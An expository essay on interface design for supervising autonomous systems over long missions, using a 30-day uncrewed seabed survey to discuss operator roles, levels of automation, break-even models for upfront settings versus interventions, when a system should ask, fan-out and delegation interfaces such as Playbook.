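# Interface Designs for Supervising Autonomous Systems over Long Missions

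## What an operator does during a long autonomous mission

In supervisory control, an operator (a person or team) configures an automated system, sets its goals, monitors it and corrects it when needed, while the system does the moment-to-moment control. Power stations, airliners, spacecraft and uncrewed submarines run this way much of the time. So do AI agents, programs that work through a long task by themselves and report back. An operator can spend effort before the system starts, by telling it in detail what to do and what to avoid, or later, by correcting it as it runs. Deciding how to divide that effort, and what kind of interface helps with each part, is harder when the system runs for a month than when it runs for an hour.

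Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain supervisory control by analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. In the strict sense of the term, a computer takes the place of the staff and closes the control loop itself. It senses, acts, senses the result and acts again, with only blanket authorization from the person above. A looser sense also covers computers that only condense data for a display, or expand a command into detailed actions without checking the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

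### Five roles on a 30-day survey

Suppose a marine institute launches a conventional uncrewed survey vehicle to map the seabed for 30 days. The vehicle spends most of its time submerged, where radio doesn't reach, and surfaces every six hours to exchange short messages with operators ashore by satellite. The operators work eight-hour shifts.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's work into a cycle of five roles: planning, teaching (their word is "instructing"), monitoring, intervening and learning. Before launch, the team plans the mission by picking the area, ordering the survey lines, giving a canyon in the north priority over the flat shelf around it, and reserving a fifth of the battery for the trip home. Teaching means putting that plan into the vehicle's software as waypoints, depth limits and rules for what to skip if time runs short. Once the vehicle dives, the operators monitor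 it by reading its report at each surfacing, and they make small adjustments, such as running a few metres higher above the bottom. On day 9 the report shows noisy data from one line, and the operator on shift intervenes by ordering the vehicle to break off and run that line again. By day 12 the team has learned that the vehicle uses more battery against the tide than anyone assumed, and it plans the remaining lines around the tide tables.

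Sheridan's *Automation* gives a six-part version of the list, which adds diagnosing before intervening. With the noisy line on day 9, for example, the operator has to work out from a short message, parts of it nearly six hours old, whether the sonar is failing or the vehicle merely hit rough water.

The operator repeats these roles in three loops of different lengths. The shortest stays within monitoring, where the operator watches and makes small changes to a setting with little or no delay. The intermediate loop goes from intervening back to teaching, and the longest goes from learning back to planning. On the survey, even the shortest loop takes six hours, because an operator who changes the depth at one contact can't see the result until the next.

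The vehicle's upfront settings are the goals, plans, limits, priorities and permissions it carries when it dives. An intervention changes what the system does for a limited time or in one case, while a reconfiguration changes the settings themselves and so governs later cases too. If a fishing fleet moves into the area on day 15, for example, the operator can intervene by telling the vehicle to stay below 40 metres until the next morning. Or the operator can reconfigure the vehicle by adding a rule to stay below 40 metres whenever the microphones pick up several ships' engines. The rule takes more care to write but saves work if the fleet comes back. It is easy to reconfigure the vehicle by accident, because a small adjustment made during monitoring becomes a reconfiguration if nobody sets it back.

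Sending the vehicle off with such settings is delegation, because the operator gives it both a task and the authority to decide, within stated limits, how to do it. The operator would like to convey intent, meaning what to achieve, what to avoid, and how to choose when these aims conflict, but settings capture intent only in part. An automated planner needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible plans, for example by adding points for each canyon line and subtracting points for each percent of battery used. Sheridan and Hennessy doubt that anyone can write a fully adequate one. They point out that nobody completely understands the real process, and that there are usually as many objective functions as there are people, who can describe theirs only vaguely. The supervisor therefore needs the power to set new subgoals during the mission, however good the plan was.

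### Asking first or acting first

The settings have to specify who makes the decisions that will come up while the vehicle is away. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator objects, and alerts the operator only in specified cases.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. Crews typically left the system in automatic. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a battery whose radar had locked on to him. Investigators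 already knew that batteries standing close together could produce false targets on the operator's screen. Fifteen seconds was too short for the operator to rule out a false target and also find out whether a real one was friendly.

A survey vehicle works much more slowly but can have the same problem. A veto is useful only if the operator can learn the facts and answer before the action happens. Under management by exception, if the vehicle announces at noon that it will drop a survey line at two o'clock, and next surfaces at six, the operator can veto the change only during the noon contact. Under management by consent, a vehicle that asks permission and gets no answer before it dives must hold its position, or do less useful work, until the next contact. A sensible team would probably mix the two, requiring consent where a mistake can't be undone (abandoning the canyon, releasing emergency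 ballast) and letting the vehicle reorder ordinary lines on its own.

### Levels of automation

Consent and exception are two points on a longer scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, with the machine doing more of the work at each level. (A teleoperator is a remotely controlled machine with sensors and usually an arm or two.) A single level for a whole system is rather coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and lets the level differ between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The survey vehicle might collect sonar data without help, flag odd echoes for an operator to check, wait for approval before it skips a survey line, and steer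 by itself.

Researchers hoped to use levels of automation for prediction as well as description. If levels have regular effects, a designer can pick one and predict its effect on an operator's workload, performance and situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing and what will happen next. The best-known such prediction, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation gives better results while everything works, but worse ones when the automation fails and a person has to take over. Linda Onnasch and colleagues drew this prediction in 2014 from a pooled analysis of 18 studies.

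Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such predictions fail in complex work. Only four of the 18 studies included participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the four with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was about −0.8 in one of the five studies, +1 in another and zero in the rest. In the nuclear experiment, situation awareness increased with more automation, whereas the lumberjack account predicts a decrease.

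Practitioners have also had difficulty using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around a scale of levels and then dropped the scale. Pilots choose the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer independently and in different combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did.

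Defenders of the scales have a decent reply. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarizes it from David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who built scales of this kind themselves. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. They offer a systematic way to study effects on awareness, workload and performance. They can change during operation, so the charge that they freeze the division of labour misses. And a designer has to decide how much to automate in any case. On the evidence itself, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered a 2019 article by the two critics, and complained among other things of low statistical power. ("DOA" is degree of automation.)

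The objection to the test is reasonable. The lumberjack effect is mainly a claim about how people perform when they have to take back manual control, and of the five studies with non-student participants, only one, with air traffic controllers, reported this. But designers who need a prediction now still lack the evidence for one. For a 30-day mission, the levels look useful as vocabulary, since they let a team state which steps wait for a person, but they are a poor guide to how well the night shift will cope on day 20.

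### What length changes

Delay harms supervisory control less than manual steering, because the system makes the fast corrections on board. But it still slows how quickly an operator can assign work and learn the results, and it makes it hard to know how much correction is enough. Sheridan and Hennessy describe operators who act too seldom, perhaps because the system has always done well, and operators who act too often, perhaps because they distrust it or don't understand what it will do if left alone. Slow feedback can keep both from learning how much is right. For example, when an operator corrects the survey vehicle after it drifts east of its line, the next report may still show most of the drift if it averages the whole six hours since the last contact. An operator who reads that as failure and sends a second correction will push the vehicle west of the line.

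An operator has very little to do between contacts. If each surfacing takes ten minutes of an operator's time, the mission's 120 surfacings take up 20 of its 720 hours. Cummings and colleagues note the same pattern in military operations, where short bursts of urgent decisions follow long inactivity, and operators must reorient themselves just when their performance matters most. Operators also become less vigilant during the quiet periods. The National Academies committee expects that people overseeing highly automated systems will normally have low awareness and be paying attention to other things, and it asks for ways to rebuild their understanding quickly when something odd happens. It adds that making the system's workings more visible helps only once someone is looking.

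A 30-day mission staffed in eight-hour shifts has 90 shifts and 89 handovers. The operator who reads an alarm on day 17 probably didn't choose the limit that triggered it, and may not know whether the limit protects the hull or reflects somebody's caution about a borrowed sensor. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a proposal to give operators, on the spot, the designers' reasons for equipment and procedures, because operators in an emergency need those reasons to judge whether it is acceptable to depart from a procedure. The same argument applies to settings a colleague entered two weeks earlier, since the next shift has to guess the reason for a limit if the interface doesn't store it.

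Priorities can change after launch. On day 14 a research ship reports a gas seep on the shelf, and the institute now cares more about the shelf than the canyon. The vehicle carries on with the canyon, and no alarm will sound because nothing has broken. Better fault displays would not help. They can clear up confusion about what is happening, as Sheridan and Hennessy observe of diagnostic displays in general, but not about what to do when goals conflict. The operator has to notice that the settings no longer match what people want, then choose between a one-time order and a lasting change to the settings.

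A long mission has more chances than a short one to run into conditions nobody foresaw. Cummings and colleagues list brittleness among the drawbacks of too much automation: a system may not handle novel events, or may work badly near the edge of the conditions its designers had in mind. If each day carries an independent 2 per cent chance of something outside the plan, the chance of at least one such event in 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. For a one-hour trial at the same rate, it is under a tenth of one per cent. Experimenters who want to study such events in an hour therefore have to stage them. Sheridan and Hennessy remark that a rare event staged in a simulator is no longer rare, and people may behave differently in response.

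### Kinds of evidence

Sheridan and Hennessy wanted research to alternate between real systems, simulators and simple laboratory tasks, because each has limitations. They report an estimate that a person typically needs at least 100 to 400 hours of varied experience to develop the control strategies of a practised operator, and few laboratory studies can provide that much. Real systems have practised operators, but no two plants are alike and experimental control is impractical.

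The evidence on long missions comes in five kinds. Design reports describe what engineers built and the problem they meant to solve, which helps show what is feasible. Controlled experiments change one feature and hold the rest steady, which is the best way to find out whether that feature causes a difference. Studies with mission operators draw on people who know the work and reveal needs that designers overlook. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, for example, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems about the move from running one vehicle to supervising several missions, and found that existing displays already failed to meet their needs. Operating records and accident reports cover full-length missions and failures too dangerous to stage in an experiment, but reconstructing the decisions is slow (one study of nuclear plant failures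 took nearly 120 hours per event). Usage logs record what large numbers of people do with AI agents in ordinary work, and are good for measuring how often people step in and how long they leave an agent alone.

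## Models of the trade-off between setting up and stepping in

An hour of work on the settings before launch can save a team dozens of small interventions later, but it can also be wasted if the settings turn out to be wrong or the mission ends too soon. A few simple models help a team judge which outcome is more likely. The figures in the worked examples are invented and only show how the quantities depend on one another.

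### When setup pays for itself

The simplest model adds up the operators' time:

total effort = setup time + (interventions per day × time per intervention × days)

In the 30-day seabed survey, the team could write brief settings in 1 hour and expect to intervene twice a day, or write detailed settings in 9 hours and expect to intervene 0.4 times a day. Each intervention takes 15 minutes. The detailed settings take 8 hours more to write but save 0.4 hours of intervention a day, so they break even after 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 days. Over the full 30 days, the detailed settings require 12 hours of work and the brief ones 16.

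But settings go out of date. Suppose the detailed ones need 3 hours of revision every 10 days because the tides, the fishing fleet or the institute's priorities have changed. This averages 0.3 hours a day, which reduces the saving to 0.1 hours a day and moves break-even to 80 days. On a 30-day mission, the brief settings now take less time in total, 16 hours compared with 21. If each revision took 4 hours, it would cancel the daily saving, and the detailed settings would never make up for their longer setup time.

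The result is also very sensitive to how long an intervention takes:

| Time per intervention | Break-even with no revision | Break-even with 3 hours of revision every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 days | never |
| 15 minutes | 20 days | 80 days |
| 30 minutes | 10 days | 16 days |

A team that wants to use the model therefore needs a realistic figure for the length of an intervention, and it's easy to underestimate this by counting only the typing. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides the time an operator of several robots spends on one of them into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out how to solve its problem, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part. On the survey, an operator who comes on shift on day 17 and has to reconstruct two weeks of other people's decisions could easily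 need half an hour to send a ten-word order.

### Why operators may not bother

Operators don't know any of these numbers when they choose how much to write. Blackwell modelled a similar choice in *First Steps in Programming* (2002). He defines programming as specifying behaviour for later instead of acting directly on what is in front of you. By that definition, setting a video recorder is programming, and so is writing upfront settings.

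Blackwell's attention investment model measures everything in units of attention (roughly, concentration added up over time). The cost is the attention needed to get the work done. The investment is the attention a person spends now in the hope of a reward, and the pay-off is the attention this saves later. The risk is the chance that no pay-off comes, or that the investment creates extra work. A person who stays up late to press "record" by hand may be acting sensibly if learning to program the recorder looks like hard work and the recording might fail anyway.

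He tested the model by simulating a computer user who has to correct a misspelling throughout a document. The user can fix each error by hand or run a search-and-replace command, which may change words it shouldn't or miss some that begin with a capital. The simulated user first reads a bit of the document to see how long it is and how often the error occurs, which also takes attention. If the document is short, the user corrects it by hand. If past experience makes programming seem very risky or demanding of attention, the simulated user may never work out what the command would involve.

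Risk is easy to add to the break-even model. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the detailed survey settings are no better than the brief ones, the average daily saving halves and break-even moves from 20 days to 40 (ignoring revisions). An operator whose last set of careful rules failed would put the chance of failure higher. So a team that keeps intervening by hand may have good reason to, although it may be relying on bad experience with an older system. Blackwell's simulation shows that his model can reproduce such choices on one small task, but not how often mission operators reason this way.

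### When a system should ask

The settings also have to specify when the system should act on its own judgement and when it should consult someone. Let p be the chance that the action it favours is wrong, L the loss if so, and c the cost of interrupting an operator, including any time the system stands idle. If it acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the operator always knows the right answer, the loss is c. It should therefore ask when

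p × L > c

Suppose the survey vehicle can drop an ordinary survey line. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that this is a mistake, and going back later would take 5 hours, so the expected loss is half an hour. If the vehicle has to hold its position until the next contact, asking would take 3 hours on average, so it should drop the line. Abandoning the canyon might have the same 10 per cent chance of being wrong but take 60 hours to put right. The expected loss is then 6 hours, so the vehicle should wait and ask.

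If the vehicle can work on another line while it waits, asking takes only 15 minutes of an operator's time. Assuming that an operator's hour and a vehicle's hour are worth the same, the vehicle should then ask about the ordinary line too. Designers can therefore give operators a say in many more decisions by giving the system other useful work while a question is open.

Operators also make mistakes. If the operator's answer would be wrong with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when (p − q) × L > c. The Patriot crews had 15 seconds to decide on a veto, so their q may not have been much smaller than p.

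*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out a fuller version of this reasoning for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: wanted help given or withheld, and unwanted help given or withheld. If wanted help brings a benefit b and unwanted help does harm h, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants help exceeds h ÷ (b + h). For example, if unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good, the system should act only when that probability is above 75 per cent.

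A system that can also ask the user has two thresholds instead of one. A question usually annoys a user less than an unwanted appointment does, but it is slower than giving the right help without asking. LookOut therefore did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. The simpler rule for the survey vehicle gives only the upper threshold, between asking and acting, and assumes that a question always carries the same penalty and always prevents the loss.

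The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system needs to be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, so the threshold is lower. Horvitz also recommends that the system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A survey vehicle could similarly postpone a doubtful line instead of dropping it.

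In practice, the probability is hard to estimate. LookOut's classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and continued to learn from each user. No comparable set of examples exists for an event such as a gas seep appearing mid-survey. In a situation its designers never considered, a system may compute a low probability of being wrong and act without asking, even though this is when an operator would most want to be consulted. The threshold is a good rule for familiar kinds of uncertainty, but designers need another safeguard for unfamiliar ones, such as a fixed list of actions that always require consent. Horvitz describes a working system but doesn't report a controlled comparison of people with and without it.

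### How many systems one person can run

An institute that owns several vehicles can use the time one vehicle leaves free to supervise the others. How much time that is depends on neglect time, which is how long a system can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it to define fan-out, the number of systems one person can run at once:

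fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a vehicle can work alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. The operator spends 10 minutes on each of six vehicles in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help.

Longer neglect time doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then reason for itself for a long time, but whose instructions take so long to write that the operator has less free time than before. In their example, if better automation doubled neglect time to 100 minutes but each set of instructions now took 30 minutes, fan-out would fall from 6 to 4.3. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, which doesn't help if the aim is to arrive quickly. Long instructions can be worthwhile when the robot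 then works for a long time. Olsen and Wood give the example of a factory robot that takes a day to set up and then works for days or months, so one person can look after a great many.

The formula also assumes that systems need help one at a time, but in practice their needs can overlap. If three vehicles need help at once, the second sits idle for 10 minutes and the third for 20. The standard queueing model for one server and a fixed group of machines can estimate the loss. Suppose there are six vehicles, with neglect times averaging 50 minutes and interaction times averaging 10, both exponentially distributed, as is usually assumed. Each vehicle then waits an average of about 14 minutes every time it needs help. On average, slightly more than one vehicle is idle in the queue, even though the operator is free about a fifth of the time. With three vehicles, the average wait falls to about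 4 minutes.

Interaction time is also likely to increase with the number of systems. Olsen and Wood expect operators to spend longer choosing which robot to help and recalling what each was doing. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress by itself, but these estimates were too long. In practice, operators redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. An operator ashore can't see a dead end on the seabed, so these early redirections would be rarer on the survey, but the distrust might be just as strong.

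For these reasons, fan-out is better used as an upper limit on the number of systems per operator than as a staffing target. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied teams of operators supervising several robots, found evidence in a computer simulation that operators may do better when they work below their maximum capacity. Long missions also call for spare capacity, because someone has to respond when several systems fail together.

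### Workload against predictability

*Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that, for a given combined competence of operator and system, reducing the operator's workload makes the system less predictable to the operator. If the survey team specifies every line and turn, it has a lot to write but knows where the vehicle will be on any given day. Asking only for good coverage of the canyon takes one sentence, but the team finds out the route later. Better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability, but with the design fixed, the team can reduce one only by increasing the other.

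Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, says that a supervisor who hands over no authority to decide gains nothing from delegating. He describes three ways to hand over more authority. The supervisor can give a broader task ("get me to Los Angeles on Monday" instead of a list of flights and hotels), require fewer approvals, or release more resources, such as a larger budget. A supervisor can also set different authority for different steps. In Miller's example, an uncrewed aircraft sent to photograph a target might need approval before take-off, choose its own route, and only recommend how to take the picture. Playbook, an interface Miller helped to develop, lets operators delegate at several levels of detail.

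Having the system report everything it does and why could make it more predictable, but reading the reports is also work. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually can't save people any mental effort if they have to stay aware of everything it is doing. He proposes that the act of delegating should determine what the system reports. For instance, a team that told its vehicle to protect the battery would get reports on battery use but not on every change of course.

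The claim fits ordinary experience of delegating to people, but it is hard to test because workload and unpredictability have no common unit, and a defender can attribute any reduction in both to better design. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear plant experiment, in which operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, suggests that the exchange is not inevitable. The claim is still a useful warning about the break-even model, which treats the number of interventions and their length as independent. An operator who steps in rarely may know less about what the vehicle has been doing, and so take longer over each intervention. If interventions took 45 minutes under the detailed settings and 15 under the brief ones, the daily saving would halve, and break-even would move from 20 days to 40 even with no revisions.

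### Intervening or reconfiguring

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) is based on the difference between a temporary intervention and a lasting reconfiguration. Its example is an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention, and the next person still gets the normal amount. If the change stays, it is a reconfiguration, and the next person gets weak coffee without knowing why.

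Herrmann thinks the system should end an intervention by itself, after a set time or a certain event, so that nobody has to remember to end it. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic emergency braking near motorway entrances because merging cars trigger it needlessly, and they occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the brake assistant for a fixed time and signals when it comes back on. Survey operators can likewise forget to lift a temporary depth limit, and a shift change makes this more likely.

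Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they demand, based mainly on how much planning and anticipation each one needs.

| Level | What the operator does | Herrmann's example | The same on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system, then lets it resume | Stopping a self-parking car until some children have passed | Holding the vehicle until a ship has gone |
| 2 | Takes over control, or alters one decision | Driving manually past a construction site | Ordering the exact course for one line |
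| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current case | Reducing speed through a scenic landscape | Allowing a greater depth on this line only |
| 4 | Makes a temporary change to see what it does | Raising an alarm threshold to see whether it prevents a false alarm | Slowing down on one line to see whether the sonar noise stops |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a future period | Reducing garden watering for some days | Setting a depth limit for next weekend |
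| 6 | Changes several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Delaying several power-hungry processes in a house until the sun is back | Moving the canyon lines to next week, which upsets the tide and battery plans for the shelf |

Herrmann thinks that if operators often have to make similar corrections, the system should be reconfigured. A driver who only has to keep a self-parking car off a tree's roots once can just take the wheel, but if the tree stands beside the driver's own parking space, the car needs a new rule. The system has to record interventions so that people can notice such patterns, and Herrmann wants operators to add their reasons. The system may then suggest a lasting change, but people should decide whether to make it.

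He doesn't say how many repetitions are enough, but the break-even model gives a rough answer. Suppose a lasting rule about fishing fleets takes 2 hours to write and test, and would save one 15-minute intervention a day. The rule is worth writing on day 15 of the survey, when it could still save up to 3.75 hours, but not on day 25, when it could save only 1.25. If nobody knows how long the fleet will stay, the team can keep intervening until the interventions have taken as long as the rule would (2 hours, or eight interventions), and then write the rule. At worst, the team spends 4 hours when it could have spent 2 had it known how long the fleet would stay. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy them.

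Operators may intervene repeatedly even when the settings are right. An operator who distrusts the vehicle, or who misreads a report averaged over six hours, may make the same needless correction every day, and turning that correction into a lasting rule would make the mistake permanent. Similar orders can also have different causes. One request to rerun a line might be due to a failing sonar, another to rough water and a third to a fussy operator. Herrmann's requirement to record reasons matters most here, because a count of interventions can't distinguish these cases.

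He says his levels come from theory, and he has not tested them on users. He explains that a test would be difficult because complete interfaces like those he describes don't exist yet, and laboratories can't easily reproduce problems that are exceptional by definition. The order of the levels is also open to question, since taking over a vehicle by hand (level 2) could demand far more concentration than moving a threshold (level 3), though it may need less planning. The distinction between intervening and reconfiguring is less clear at level 5, where an operator can change the rules for a whole class of future cases and only an end date keeps the change temporary.

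### When the work arrives

Two designs that demand the same total effort can suit operators very differently, because an hour of work is easier to fit into a quiet afternoon than into an emergency. Human-factors researchers use the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work when the operator already has little to do and add to it at the busiest moments. The usual example is an airliner's flight computer. It reduces the pilots' work during the cruise, which is already quiet, but when a controller changes the runway shortly before landing, the pilots may have to type in a new route while descending, talking on the radio and looking for other aircraft.

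The detailed survey settings could be clumsy in this way. They lead to only 12 interventions in 30 days, or 3 hours of work, but the interventions don't arrive evenly, because the same bad weather or faulty sensor tends to cause several at once. If six problems come up at a single surfacing, they need an hour and a half of attention, but the contact lasts only ten minutes, and the vehicle may dive again with most of them unsolved. Revisions to the settings also bunch up, because people usually discover that a rule is out of date when conditions change.

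This timing favours upfront work, because a team can mostly choose when to do it, although the last days before a launch tend to be hectic. The break-even model can account for timing by counting an hour of intervention at a busy time as two or three ordinary hours. The right multiplier is unknown and depends on the design. For example, if the vehicle can hold its position safely for six hours, the operator can deal with six problems one after another, though this takes up an afternoon.

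A system can also choose better moments to interrupt. Horvitz measured how long several LookOut users spent on an email before calling up the scheduling service. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. These delays lasted seconds, whereas a survey vehicle has only four contacts a day, one of which may fall at three in the morning. In both cases, waiting for a better moment makes the interruption less disruptive but delays the answer. The vehicle might therefore hold a question about next week's survey lines for the day shift but send a question about a leak at once.

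### What operators can't yet say

The break-even model counts operators' hours but not what the mission achieves. A team can keep its hours very low by ignoring the vehicle and accepting a poor map. A more serious gap is that the model assumes operators know what they want and only need time to write it down.

*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) reports that experienced operators had trouble with automated planners the US Navy developed for uncrewed vehicles. They struggled to specify missions in the form the planners required and to understand why the planners produced the plans they did. The paper explains this by distinguishing three kinds of goal. Explicit goals are those the operator enters, such as finding threats in an area. Implicit goals are those the operator has but doesn't enter, such as not alerting the enemy. Pre-programmed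 goals are already in the software, such as saving fuel. The operator judges a plan by the explicit and implicit goals, while the planner scores it by the explicit and pre-programmed ones. A plan can therefore score well and still look wrong to the operator, and the mismatch grows as the vehicles carry out the plan.

Linegang and colleagues offer this explanation of the Navy's difficulties but did not test it in an experiment. They also designed displays to show all three kinds of goal, and the experts who saw them had contradictory reactions. Those reactions aren't an independent test of the theory, because the team used it to help decide which criticisms to act on. But the distinction is useful for a long mission because it separates two reasons for a missing setting. Sometimes the operator knows the goal but didn't think to mention it, and a good form or checklist might prompt for it.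 At other times the operator has no view until a real case comes up. Before launch, for example, nobody on the survey team could have said how much of the canyon they would give up for a gas seep on the shelf.

More setup time can't prevent interventions of the second sort, which come from preferences nobody could have stated in advance. If these make up half of the two daily interventions under the brief settings, even perfect settings leave one intervention a day. Nine hours of setup would then save 0.25 hours a day and break even at 32 days, two days after the survey ends. Experimenters can count how often operators change their settings, but the count doesn't show which changes a better form would have prevented.

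Interventions also show operators what they want, a benefit the model omits. A team could spend an hour on brief settings, intervene twice a day for five days while noting the reasons, and then spend 4 hours writing detailed settings for what turned out to matter. If that reduced interventions to 0.4 a day for the remaining 25 days, the total would be 1 + 2.5 + 4 + 2.5 = 10 hours, less than either of the original choices. However, the vehicle would run on rough settings for the first five days, which is acceptable if its mistakes would only require rerunning a few lines, but not if one of them could lose the vehicle.

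## Designs for telling a system what is wanted

Operators can tell a system in advance only what its interface lets them express. For example, a form that accepts only waypoints and depth limits gives them no way to say that the canyon matters more than the shelf. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to delegate to an automated system, each of which gives the system a corresponding duty. Design reports on interfaces for these methods show what operators can express, but not whether they do better as a result.

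### Five methods of delegating

| Method | What the survey team might enter | What the vehicle must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a complete map of the canyon by day 30 | Reach the goal by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Full or partial plan | Run lines 1 to 40 in order, then come home | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Things to avoid | Stay out of the shipping lane | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
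| Things to include | Rerun line 12 halfway through, to check the sonar | Do them if possible, and report if not |
| Policy | A canyon line is worth three shelf lines | Get as much value as it can by these rules |

A goal is quick to write, but it doesn't specify how to achieve it. If the team asks only for a complete map by day 30, the vehicle could run fast and high above the bottom and return with a blurred one. The team wanted a sharp map but didn't think to say so. Linegang and colleagues blamed implicit goals like this one for the Navy's trouble with its planners.

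A plan has the opposite weakness, because it fixes the steps and the vehicle has to follow them even when they no longer serve any purpose. If noise from a drilling ship spoils the sonar data on day 10, the vehicle can still run all 40 lines in order and correctly report them complete. A partial plan leaves more room to adapt, but the planning software fills the gaps using its own assumptions.

A list of things to avoid, which the permission settings of AI agents often include, covers only the dangers somebody thought of. A long list can also rule out every route. If the team tells the vehicle to stay out of the shipping lane and at least 2 kilometres from any ship, one anchored ship could close the only remaining way into the canyon. Things to include cause less obvious problems, because they use up time and battery. Each one looks harmless when someone adds it, but a required visit to a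 calibration buoy 40 kilometres away could take most of a day.

The first four methods require the system to report when it can't comply. On the survey, such a report could take up to six hours to arrive, so the team also has to say what the vehicle should do in the meantime. Miller doesn't require such a report for a policy. Some plan always scores highest under a policy, so a badly written one leads to a poor plan without any warning.

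### Playbook

In American football, a captain can call a play by name and rely on every player to know roughly what to do. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) apply this idea to uncrewed combat aircraft in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. They write that each uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. The research programme that partly funded their work wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

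Playbook depends on a task model that the operator and the planning software share. The model breaks each task into smaller ones and records which are compulsory, which are optional and which must come first. A ground attack, for instance, must include flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing the enemy's air defences. Flying in must begin with take-off. Because the software already has this information, the operator never has to supply it.

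In the prototype, an operator plans a mission in four steps:

1. The operator chooses a play. The screen opens with three of them: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences.
2. The operator supplies the details the play requires. Airfield denial needs a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator picks each one from a menu and then clicks on a map, and the software knows what the click refers to.
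3. The operator adds further detail only where it matters. Menus offer optional tasks and leave out those that earlier choices have made impossible. The operator can open the task of flying in, for example, and choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, or can choose particular aircraft.
4. The operator presses "Finish Plan". The planner completes the plan without changing anything the operator specified, or explains why it can't, perhaps because the target lies beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The operator can then withdraw some choices and try again.

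An operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four required details. For a survey, a play called "map an area" might require a boundary, a line spacing, a launch point and a recovery point. The team could require that the canyon be mapped first and let the planner choose the order of the lines. The team would find out before launch if the lines needed more battery than the vehicle would have after reserving a fifth for the trip home.

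Miller and colleagues give a good reason not to specify everything. A commander could in principle plan an aircraft's wing flaps to a hundredth of a degree and a hundredth of a second, but the plan would be out of date before take-off. They therefore distinguish the most detailed level at which a person would want to give orders from the most detailed level the software needs. On the survey, the equivalent of the flap plan would be choosing the rudder angle for day 20 in advance. In the break-even model, such detail adds setup time and saves no interventions.

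The planner's approval is only as reliable as its data. If it has the wrong figure for battery use against the tide, which the survey team discovered only on day 12, it will approve a plan the vehicle can't complete. An operator who calls a play by name also authorizes every version of it, including any they would have rejected.

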